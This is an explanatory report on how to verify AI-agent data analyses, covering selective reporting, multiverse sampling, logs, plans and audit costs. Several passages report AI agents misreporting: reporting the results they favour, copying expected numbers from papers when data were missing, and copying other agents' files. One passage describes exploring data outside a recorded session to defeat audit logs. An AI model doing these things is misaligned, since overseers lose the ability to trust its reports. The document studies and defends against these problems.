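Research on citations suggests a risk that people will trust AI-written analyses because they come with sources, without checking those sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with an AI's help. It adds that, in some studies, people often didn't check the sources. Law and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less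 on wrong ones. Sources could have both effects if enough people opened the links.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some of a chatbot's answers came with random citations. When people checked these citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance). Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, but that doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people who are already suspicious are probably more likely to check.

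There is less evidence for code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers' trust in an AI reviewer depended on how it presented its explanations. Trust averaged 3.99 when the explanations referred to specific changes in the code and 3.41 with the least trusted format. These scores don't show whether the higher trust was justified.

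None of these studies shows whether code raises trust when it has nothing to do with the claim. An experiment like the one with random citations could test this by attaching the script from a different analysis and measuring whether readers believed the number more. Law's second experiment offers only a hint. Although four of the ten statements were false, people who saw code rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.37 for people who saw only the statements. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but one participant concluded that the facts appeared accurate because they "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations".

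## Whether a record can reveal results selected from many analyses

A reader can find a coding error by studying the code, but an analysis selected from many may contain no errors. It can run correctly and use a reasonable method even though the unreported analyses disagree with it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best AI model caught 99% of the errors in one part of a benchmark for policy research, but even a model that caught every error would not detect this kind of selection if the reported analysis had none.

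Suppose the training scheme has no effect. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of it, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only that test, the official will get the same p-value every time she re-runs it.

Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive usually lies between the 5% for a single test and the 64% for 20 independent tests. The overlap also means that false positives tend to occur together, so an agent that finds one will often find several similar ones, which it can present as evidence that the first is robust.

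Readers can allow for multiple tests if they know how many were run. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude examine whether economists in 20 research programmes had become less likely to thank a human assistant. Four programmes showed a significant fall when tested separately, but only one remained significant in a test that took all 20 into account. Wallsten also discloses that he found the sharpest change, in a series with just 28 papers in 2026, after inspecting every programme. Without these disclosures, a paper on that series alone could have looked striking.

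### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

People select results too. Olken's *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* cites a demonstration that researchers with opposite agendas could have assembled two coherent but contradictory sets of results from the same economics study. With AI agents, such selection takes much less effort and is easier to observe.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating its belief and a direction to analyse the data rigorously, but no direction to favour a particular result. Each agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. There were 20 agents for each of the eight beliefs, so the study produced 160 reports.

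On all four questions, the reports tended to match the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same survey. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two groups still reported opposite effects, but the gap was less than half as large.

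An AI reviewer based on a different model, GPT-5.4, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training rated 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers agreed only weakly, so the soundness of many analyses was probably debatable. An AI agent had repaired some of the statistical tests before the AI review.

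The reviewers were asked to look for serious errors, not selection, and they saw only a summary of the reported analysis, without the code or the other 99 analyses, so these pass rates don't show that they were careless. The study shows that selected results can pass an ordinary review, but it doesn't show whether reviewers with the full log would have noticed the selection.

The logs do show how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when the agents chose which analyses to report. In one case, two agents found almost identical negative estimates. The agent with anti-immigration instructions treated them as evidence, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and tried another method. Either response could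 be reasonable on its own.

An auditor can compare the reported result with the agent's other attempts, which can expose a biased final choice. But if the agent mostly explored analyses that favoured its belief, the chosen result may look typical of those in the log.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested the effects of explicit instructions to search for supporting results, as well as the effects of beliefs. They ran 4,946 analyses using three datasets, four models and five personas. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, so they couldn't disagree merely by answering different questions. The neutral, positive and negative personas differed in how plausible their instructions made the hypothesis sound. The fourth persona was told to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth was openly encouraged to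 search for statistically significant results.

The fifth persona's runs supported the hypothesis more often than the negative persona's, by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected 57% of the fifth persona's runs and 21% of the negative persona's. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. So a transcript can help an auditor catch an aggressive search, although the auditor's job would have been easier if the transcripts included the instructions to search. Bertran and colleagues had no comparison group of auditors without transcripts.

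Beliefs alone had a modest effect in this study, which seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' result, possibly because they required every agent to run 100 analyses and then pick one, giving beliefs more opportunities to influence the outcome. This study fixed the quantity to be estimated, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed it too.

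### Why agreement among agents is weak evidence

Agents can disagree even when nobody gives them a belief. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 agents, 100 based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, to test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a US stock-market fund. One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Both numbers can be correct because dollar volume also depends on the share price, but a report with only one could mislead readers.

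The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. After reading them, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, some of the spread disappeared, mostly because they copied those reports. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had found and copied each other's files.

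The choice of statistics also depended on the model. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% measured market efficiency with one family of statistics, while every Opus agent used another. A ministry that ran one model twenty times might therefore get similar answers because the model tends to choose the same method, not because the finding is robust.

### Sampling the analyses that someone could have run

Multiverse analysis addresses selection by running many reasonable analyses of the same data and reporting all the results. A fork is a point where the analyst must make a choice, and a specification is a complete set of these choices. For the training scheme, the forks might include the follow-up date, the comparison group and the definition of employment. Sorting the estimates from smallest to largest produces a specification curve, which shows whether the reported estimate is typical.

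Miao and colleagues automate this with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote three personas: one for immigration, one against it and one neutral.
2. The researchers ran 20 agents with each persona. Each agent tried about 100 specifications, giving roughly 6,000 in total.
3. The software logged every specification and its result, not just the one the agent preferred.
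4. AI reviewers removed specifications with major errors, leaving 4,392.
5. The researchers compared each published result with this distribution.

The last step gives the m-value, short for multiverse value:

```
m  =  2 × the smaller of:
          share of sampled results at or below the reported result
          share of sampled results at or above the reported result
```

Suppose the official samples 1,000 sound analyses of the training scheme and only 20 give an effect of 3.1 points or more. The m-value is 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04, which puts the reported effect among the most extreme 4% of the sample. An m-value is based on what different analyses would give with the same data, whereas a p-value is based on what the same analysis would give with different data. A result can therefore have a very small p-value and still be unusual among the results of the analyses that someone could have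 run.

On immigration, 71% of the sampled analyses gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty here than the sampling of people did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among statistically significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

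Some human results may have differed from the agents' for good reasons, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. Gao and Xiao's agents also explored a narrower range of methods than people. All 150 fitted a trend line, though their instructions may have encouraged this, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study calculated relative changes. A small m-value is therefore a reason to question a result, but it doesn't prove that someone selected it.

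A large m-value doesn't prove honesty either. The sample depends on the prompts, the personas and the reviewers' standards, and agents with strong beliefs may widen the distribution, so that a selected result looks ordinary. But the m-values were fairly stable when the researchers rebuilt the distribution with a different model. The two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results.

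Gao and Xiao found that repeated runs mostly reveal the same decision points, so they propose listing those points directly. One agent reads a published paper's data and code and lists the possible choices at each point. A second agent rejects invalid options and decides how to test significance before anyone calculates an estimate. A third writes a program that runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the program.

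They applied this to ten papers and ran 1,755 specifications. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the result held in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another. Five papers explicitly stated that their results were robust, but their own data did not support this.

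These figures may make the papers look more fragile than they are. The AI agents often chose a stricter test of significance than the original researchers did, and reasonable experts may disagree with that. Only five of the papers were chosen at random. A fragile result also doesn't show that the researchers tried the other versions of the analysis. But the official could use the same method to find out which choice the 3.1 depends on, even if the agent kept no log.

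She would need the data, and probably the original code as a starting point. Where researchers have published both, she could apply the method to a very large number of studies. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes software that includes an automated sensitivity analysis and has processed 4,452 replication packages.

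### Choices that appear only in the code

A sampled or listed set of forks can still miss choices that nobody thought to include. Bertran and colleagues sorted the choices in one group of analyses into 21 categories, and about a third of the 1,120 items did not fit any of them. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) work from the code instead of a fixed list:

1. A language model divides each script into lines that make an analytical choice and lines that don't.
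2. It links each choice to any sentence in the report that describes it.
3. It groups choices that do the same thing under different names.
4. To identify a fork, it considers whether one competent analyst could do both things in the same script. If not, the two are alternatives. Extra checks of robustness don't count as doing both.
5. A person reviews uncertain groupings, with the relevant code and text alongside.

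They tried it on 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses and 19 by human teams, all about whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About 7–9% of the choices were "silent", meaning they were in the code but not in the report. Many others were hard to identify from the text, and software that read only the reports recovered about 64% of the choices in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. The filter that drops the early leavers is a silent choice, so an auditor who built a multiverse from the ministry's report alone would probably leave it out.

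Balaji and colleagues found 17 forks that many analysts reached and resolved differently. How an analyst calculated the standard errors had the most influence on whether the AI analyses supported the hypothesis. But together the 17 forks explained only about 26% of the variation in these verdicts in analyses held back for testing. A map of the main choices can therefore help an auditor decide what to examine, but it can't show the results of analyses that nobody ran.

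### All the runs, their order and the plan

Sampling shows whether a result is unusual. To find out whether the producer actually selected it, the auditor needs a record of what the producer did. Part of the ministry's log might read:

```
Mon 09:00   plan      12 months, waiting list, any job
Mon 09:20   run 1     12 months, waiting list, any job            0.9
Mon 10:05   run 17    12 months, similar job-seekers, any job     3.1
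Mon 11:30   run 40    24 months, similar job-seekers, full-time   0.4
Mon 11:45   report    uses run 17
```

The official can use the number of runs to judge how sceptical to be. If the 3.1 had a standard error of 1.4, its p-value would be about 0.03. The simplest correction for 40 tests requires a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the result would not be significant. This correction is too strict when the tests overlap as much as these do, but she can't make any correction without the number of runs. The count has to include failed and abandoned runs, because otherwise an agent could keep an analysis out of it by stopping as soon as the result looked disappointing.

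The official needs to know the order of the runs to tell whether the agent was searching for a result or checking one. If the agent had obtained 3.1 in its first run and then tried 39 alternatives, those would be robustness tests, and the report should describe their results. Here the agent tried the planned analysis first, got 0.9 and then tried others. There may be an innocent reason, such as a mistake in the waiting list, so she should also look at what the agent recorded between the runs.

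The plan shows which analysis the agent intended to run before it knew the results. Social scientists call this a pre-analysis plan. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) compares the researcher to a drug manufacturer that chooses which statistics to show a regulator. A specific plan leaves less room for that choice. If the ministry's plan said only "compare employment after the scheme", all 40 runs would comply with it. A plan written after run 17 would be equally useless, so an outside party should record when it was deposited.

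Changing a plan for good reasons is acceptable if the change is visible. Dong fixed the hypotheses and stopping rules for each study of AI auditors before making the first model call, numbered later amendments, and identified the two analyses that did not follow this procedure. The auditing software records every model call in a ledger and links each verdict to the exact version of the files it concerns.

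### Plan audits and decision records

A plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the report. Repo, who has developed an AI tool for this comparison, notes that researchers often depart from their plans without disclosing it and that reviewers lack the time to check. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*, by Clemens and Mahajan (2026), examines how well AI can make the comparison.

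*RegCheck* (Cummins, 2026) is one such tool already in use. A user uploads a plan and the finished paper, and the tool extracts the relevant passages from each, judges whether they are consistent and highlights them in the originals. It does not yet compare the paper with the code, so if the ministry's plan and report both said "participants", it could find them consistent even though the code removed 2,000 people. It also can't detect that an agent ran 40 analyses and then reported the planned one only because it was favourable. That is less of a problem, because the planned analysis was the right one to report anyway.

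It is less clear how much plans improve research. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021), a study of 195 early plans in political science and economics, points out that people had promoted plans without evidence that they make research more credible.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes a decision record for choices that arise during the work. He points out that journals make researchers declare their use of AI but don't make them explain which decisions it influenced. If researchers kept brief notes on those decisions as they worked, other people could check them. For run 17, an entry might record that the agent proposed replacing the waiting list because it contained only 300 people, that the effect had been 0.9 before the change, and that an official approved the change. Such an entry would be much quicker to read than a full trace log.

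Evidence from the World Bank suggests that agents don't reliably explain their analytical choices unprompted. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that agents scored between 77% and 81% on a test the Bank uses to hire research assistants, but that their code was complex and their reasons for these choices were unclear.

Trattner is also concerned with how AI helps researchers decide what to study. Neither a multiverse nor a log of one project would capture this. Suppose the system had evaluated 12 training schemes and reported only the one that seemed to work. Every reasonable analysis of that scheme might give a similar result, so its m-value would look fine, but the official would still need to know about the other 11.

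A decision record still depends on whoever writes it. The agents with opposing beliefs about immigration both had sensible reasons for their next step, and either reason would have looked acceptable in a decision record. Entries are most useful when they include the results the agent had already seen, because a reader can then check whether every change raised the estimate.

### Exploration outside the recorded session

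A producer can get around all these records by exploring the data elsewhere first. It could run 100 analyses on another computer, choose the best, write a plan for it and then carry out that plan in a clean, fully recorded session. Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 for each set of 100 analyses, so the expense would deter few producers. Signed logs don't help, because they would accurately record the clean session but not the analyses run before it.

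The ministry can do more about this than most readers, because it controls the register. It could require the producer to deposit a plan, then allow access only inside a recorded environment. It could also hold back some of the data. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project that ran its planned test on years of data that its operators had never read. Here, the agent could freely explore a random half of the participants and comparison group, then submit one analysis for the ministry to run on the other half. If the scheme had no effect, the chance of a false positive in that final test would be about 5%, however many analyses the agent had tried.

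The drawback is that halving the sample makes the estimate less precise. The standard error rises by about 40%, so an error of 1.4 points becomes about 2.0, and a real effect of 3.1 points would often fail to reach significance. For a small scheme, waiting for next year's participants might be better.

Neither method works for data that the producer already has, such as a public survey. Even in a new session, a language model may draw on published results from its training. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings of the red-card study instead of analysing the data. The title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests another option where a language model supplies the measurements. If the ministry and the producer agreed to label the caseworkers' notes with a model that had not yet been released, the producer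 couldn't try different prompts on it in advance.

For public data, the best defence is probably for the auditor to sample the analyses herself. Even if a producer hides its own 100 runs, she can run others and find that few of them give 3.1. But the producer could sample the same way in advance and choose a question for which its preferred answer looks typical. The auditor can make this harder by adding forks and using models that the producer didn't know she would use.

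## What verification costs and how far AI can lower it

Whether the official re-runs one script or samples a thousand other analyses, checking the training-scheme report involves three kinds of work: making the record, re-running it, and judging whether the analysis is right. Software has made the first two much easier. Only the third would reveal the missing early leavers, and it still takes the most human time.

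### Making a record and running it again

An AI agent's record costs little to make because software can capture it automatically. Even evidence that a particular program ran is cheap to produce. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) tested attested execution, which relies on a secure processor's signature. The average cost per paper was $1.35 on one cloud service and $1.80 on another.

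The same paper compares this with the $79 per submission that the journal *Management Science* began charging in August 2025 to fund reproducibility checks. It calculates that attestation would cost about 600 times less. But a signature shows only that a program produced an output, while a human checker can also notice that a file is missing or that nobody has explained where the data came from.

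People who prepare packages by hand often need more than one attempt. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*, the American Economic Association's checking lab has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each. The lab handles about 400 articles a year, and undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all of the checks. This suggests that running someone else's code takes care and patience more than expertise in economics.

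Manual checks are still expensive, and they take weeks to months. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, put the association's cost at about $750 per article and the average across ten leading economics journals at about $365, a figure from *Economics of Research Reproducibility* (2022). If *Management Science* accepts 8% of submissions, a typical rate, its $79 submission fee raises about $990 per published article.

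Verifying an analysis takes far longer without the original code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a team that spent about 45 hours rebuilding the results of one 1996 article from its description. Although the description was fairly explicit, the team couldn't tell how the original author had built a scale measuring racism, and worried about forcing its own version to match the published numbers. An AI system did about as well as the team.

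### Reading a 42,000-line analysis

To judge whether an analysis is right, someone usually has to read at least part of the code, and an average Kosmos run executes about 42,000 lines. Jason Cohen's study of code reviews at Cisco, in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), found that reviewers detected defects best when they read fewer than 300 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, reading all the code from one run would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, and would cost $8,400 at $60 an hour.

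Human analyses are much shorter. The 48 social science packages in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) average 5,599 lines, which would take about 19 hours to review at the same rate. Cohen's reviewers were software engineers reading changes to a product, so his rate may not apply to data analysis. An analyst could probably skim routine plotting code several times faster. But even at 1,000 lines an hour, the Kosmos run would take 42 hours.

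An auditor rarely needs to read all the code from a run. Each run produces 75 to 100 claims, with roughly 420 to 560 lines of code per claim, so an official who relies on one claim might be able to check its code in under two hours. Software can help her find the relevant lines by tracing the variables back from the reported number and leaving out every line that couldn't have affected it.

Of the lines that remain, the most important are usually those that:

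- remove or add people;
- join two tables;
- define the outcome, such as what counts as a job;
- fill in missing values;
- choose the comparison group;
- calculate the uncertainty.

One such line drops the ministry's early leavers. Code that several claims depend on, such as the step that loads and cleans the data, is also worth checking early because a mistake there affects all of them.

This shortcut won't reveal a missing step, because working backwards from a number leads only to code that exists. It also leaves out the discarded analyses, but the official can usually judge those by how many there were and what results they gave, without reading their code.

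### A trial of human and AI checking in 2024

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test how well people check published analyses and whether AI helps them. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from one article, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organizers had already reproduced the selected results, so they knew the replication packages worked.

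Some teams used no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people weren't allowed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance. The models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old.

| | Humans alone | Humans with AI help | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
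| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claim, as teams with AI help. The difference was barely significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) but clearer after the researchers adjusted for the event, the software and the team's experience (p = 0.006). Teams with ChatGPT may have read less of the code themselves, but the trial can't show that. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

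The trial also shows that judging an analysis is much harder than running it again. Human-only teams averaged 2.8 members, so reproducing the results took just under four person-hours if everyone took part. They then had most of the day left to look for errors, but missed most of them. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the known errors in its article. The published differences between groups imply that human-only teams missed about 78% and AI-led teams about 93%.

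Paid auditors might do better than the participants, who all became co-authors of the paper however well their team did and so had little reason to work extra hours. The AI-led condition also combined a weak model with people who weren't allowed to look at the material, so its results are a poor guide to how well an agent that can open files and fix its own code would do.

### Agents in 2026

Later agents reproduce results much more reliably. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers, and used it to test Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex). Nobody helped the agents during the runs.

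Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. In nearly half of the tasks Codex failed, it never got the code to work, often because of missing packages or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all such problems by itself.

Like the organizers of the 2024 trial, Alizadeh and colleagues chose results they could already reproduce. The scores therefore measure how well the agents run working packages, not how many published packages work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

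In a harder test by Kohler and colleagues, agents received the data and a description of the methods with all the results removed, and had to write the code themselves. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, produced coefficients with the same sign as the original 91% of the time. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the agent's coefficients were within the original 95% confidence interval. It also used many more tokens, took longer and cost more than the other agents.

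Its estimates would still be weak grounds for accusing anyone of an error. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the other agents again on the same papers, between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. The researchers' software traced the largest share of discrepancies to information missing from the papers. One paper, for example, left out which number in the data stood for Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. The original code would have settled this immediately, so requiring code should make AI audits cheaper and more reliable, as it does for human audits.

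Agents that work without the code are better at checking a broad conclusion than an exact number. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 test one claim from each of 180 studies, with five runs per study and a limit of $5 per run. In the 169 studies that produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect only 24% of the time. Withholding the original paper's methods section did not change the 24% figure. The agent evidently relied mostly on the claim and the data, so this kind of re-analysis is a weak test of whether an analyst followed the method described.

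AI checks cost far less per paper than human ones:

| Check | What it covers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| American Economic Association | People check and run the package | About $750 |
| Average of ten economics journals | People run the package | About $365 |
| Gao and Xiao | AI runs many alternative analyses | $28–96 |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | AI re-analyses one claim five times | At most $25 |
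| *FactReview* | AI checks a paper's claims and runs an experiment | $14.40 |

Gao and Xiao's median cost was $56, and each paper took two to five hours of agent time. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system for peer review, and $3.20 of its cost was for language models. None of the AI figures appears to include the time people spend reading the results. Development is expensive too. *The Replication Engine*, by Brodeur and Barbarioli, proposes a US government programme that would spend $10 million over three years to build an automated checking service and use it on 15,000 papers. That is about $670 per paper, close to what the American Economic Association pays people to check one, although the cost should fall once the software is built.

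Reading the results could easily become the largest expense. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) used agents to audit 50 papers from two journals on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. The agents rebuilt each experiment from the paper, ran the authors' code and compared the results. Each audit took about 40 minutes, and the agents flagged 1,105 possible errors in total. In one paper, the authors claimed that their method was 2.5 times as fast as another, but according to their own data it was only 1.32 times as fast. In another, the authors had divided by the wrong sample size, which made every confidence interval 41% too wide.

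Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,105 reported errors are real or how many errors the agents missed. Udell plans to have authors and other experts judge the reported ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 276 hours, compared with 33 hours for the audits. Udell quotes results for other AI checkers as a rough guide. Experts confirmed 83.2% of 316 sampled findings from one system. The best model in one test located 39.1% of planted errors, and the best model in another found 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and code.

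Journals have begun to use such tools anyway. In August 2026 the American Economic Association adopted Refine, an AI tool that looks for technical mistakes in papers its journals have asked, or may ask, authors to revise. Authors receive the feedback and choose which suggestions to address (Rousseau 2026, *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*). This probably avoids many arguments over false alarms, but it also lets authors ignore real errors.

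### Comparison with formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do nearly all of the verification. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the results already proved. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it. A person only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. The statement may be only a few lines long, even if the proof is 42,000 lines long.

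Supplying proof code that a computer can check is a practical option for AI-written mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model. About 45% came with such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the rest, mathematicians still have to read the argument or formalize it.

Data analysis has no equally easy check. In principle, someone could prove that the ministry's code correctly calculates the employment rate of everyone whose record is marked `completed`. The proof would pass the checker, but the report would still be wrong to call those people "all participants". A proof checker also can't establish that the comparison group resembles the participants or that the employment register is accurate, because those are facts about the world.

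Selective reporting also matters much less for proofs than for data analyses. A theorem that an AI system proves on its 40th attempt is as true as one it proves on its first. But if the system tries 40 analyses of the training scheme and reports only the most favourable, the other 39 affect how much anyone should believe the reported result.

Some claims in Udell's audits are closer to the mathematical case. One paper described a routine as always finding the exact minimum. The routine returned 3 for a small problem, and trying every possibility gave 2. This one example refutes the claim, and anyone can check it in moments. An auditor can get some of the same benefit in data analysis by turning parts of a report into claims that a program can test. For example, a program could test whether the analysis includes all 10,000 people who enrolled, and the ministry's code would fail that test.

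### When an audit pays

The reasoning that told the official whether reading the code was worth her time also applies to a whole audit:

```
an audit pays if   p × c × L  >  C

p = chance that the analysis contains a consequential error
c = chance that the audit catches it
L = loss avoided by catching it
C = cost of the audit
```

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an estimate is badly wrong, and the ministry would waste $500,000 if it expanded the training scheme because of that error. An audit by three people working a seven-hour day at $60 an hour each costs $1,260. If they have a 22% chance of catching the error, like the human-only teams in the 2024 trial, the audit saves 0.10 × 0.22 × $500,000 = $11,000 on average. The audit is well worth doing, even though it will usually miss the error if there is one.

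Dividing the cost by p × c gives the smallest loss that justifies an audit. The next table keeps p at 10%. The AI audit costs $56, the median in Gao and Xiao's study, plus $330 for a person to check 22 possible errors, the average number in Udell's audits, at 15 minutes each. Its 40% catch rate is close to what other AI checkers achieved in tests Udell cites. The 60% catch rate for reading every line is a guess.

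| Audit | Cost | Chance of catching the error | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI audit, with a person checking its findings | About $390 | 40% | About $10,000 |
| Three people for a day | $1,260 | 22% | About $57,000 |
| One person reading all 42,000 lines | $8,400 | 60% | $140,000 |

These catch rates come from different kinds of errors and papers, so they don't show that AI auditors are better than people. In the table, human time makes up about 85% of the AI audit's cost. If the AI system reported only the five findings most likely to change the conclusion, checking them would cost $75 instead of $330. The audit would then be worth its cost when the potential loss is above about $3,300, as long as the real error was among the five.

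The chance of an error is also hard to know. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook reported coding errors in about a quarter of the published studies they examined, but many of those errors wouldn't have changed a decision. For AI-written reports, the ministry could estimate the rate by thoroughly auditing a random sample, which would help it decide how closely to check the rest.

Delay can cost more than the audit. Suppose a three-month check postpones a scheme that works, and each month without it costs $20,000 in lost benefits. If there is a 90% chance that the estimate is sound, the expected cost of waiting is 0.90 × 3 × $20,000 = $54,000, far more than the $11,000 the audit would save. A one-day check avoids nearly all of this cost, which may be the strongest argument for using AI in urgent decisions. False alarms have a similar cost if they lead the ministry to drop a good scheme.

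But one audit can protect many decisions. If the ministry uses the same code to evaluate 200 local schemes, an error in that code affects all of them. Even a $5,000 loss per scheme would total $1 million, enough to justify reading every line.

The calculation also depends on who pays for checking and who benefits. Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon (2024) argue in *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* that journals check too little. An author can publish an article in only one journal, while readers can read several, so journals compete for authors by asking less of them. Much of the benefit of checking also goes to people outside academia, who don't pay for it. The paper estimates that journals could halve the cost of checking accepted papers by coordinating. A company that sells AI-written reports may have similar reasons to check too little, because its customers bear most of the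 losses from errors. The ministry could change this by making the company pay for errors that an audit finds.

### When AI audits AI

A second AI audit can save more than it costs if it catches errors the first one misses. If each audit has a 40% chance of catching an error and their mistakes are independent, adding the second raises the chance of catching it from 40% to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. With a 10% chance of an error and a possible loss of $50,000, the second audit saves another 0.10 × 0.24 × $50,000 = $1,200 on average, about three times its cost, but it would save nothing if both audits missed exactly the same errors.

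An AI reviewer is likely to miss some of the same errors as the AI that wrote the analysis. AI reviews hardly reduced the disagreements among Gao and Xiao's agents, and six of the runs in Wu and colleagues' clinical study lost the same 184 eyes from the data. Another copy of that model might well approve the code.

AI auditors may also be too ready to agree with the report they're checking. In the 82 studies that human analysts had also re-analysed, Holtdirk and colleagues' agent reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human analysts. Its effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones (r = 0.46) but hardly at all with those from the human re-analyses (r = 0.11). This suggests that the agent was a less independent check than another analyst would have been, though it doesn't prove that the agent was biased, because the human analysts were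 freer to choose their own methods.

Alizadeh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Ten of their tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the package. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code did it 63% of the time and Codex 90%. When they failed, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper.

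The researchers then gave the agents the paper and told them to choose the analyses that best matched it. Codex's score fell further, to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly higher than with the paper alone, so for that agent the damage seems to have come from seeing the answer. Holtdirk and colleagues found that telling their agent to be supportive or sceptical made little difference, but their agent always had data to analyse. The danger is probably greatest when the package is incomplete and the agent can easily fill the gap from the report.

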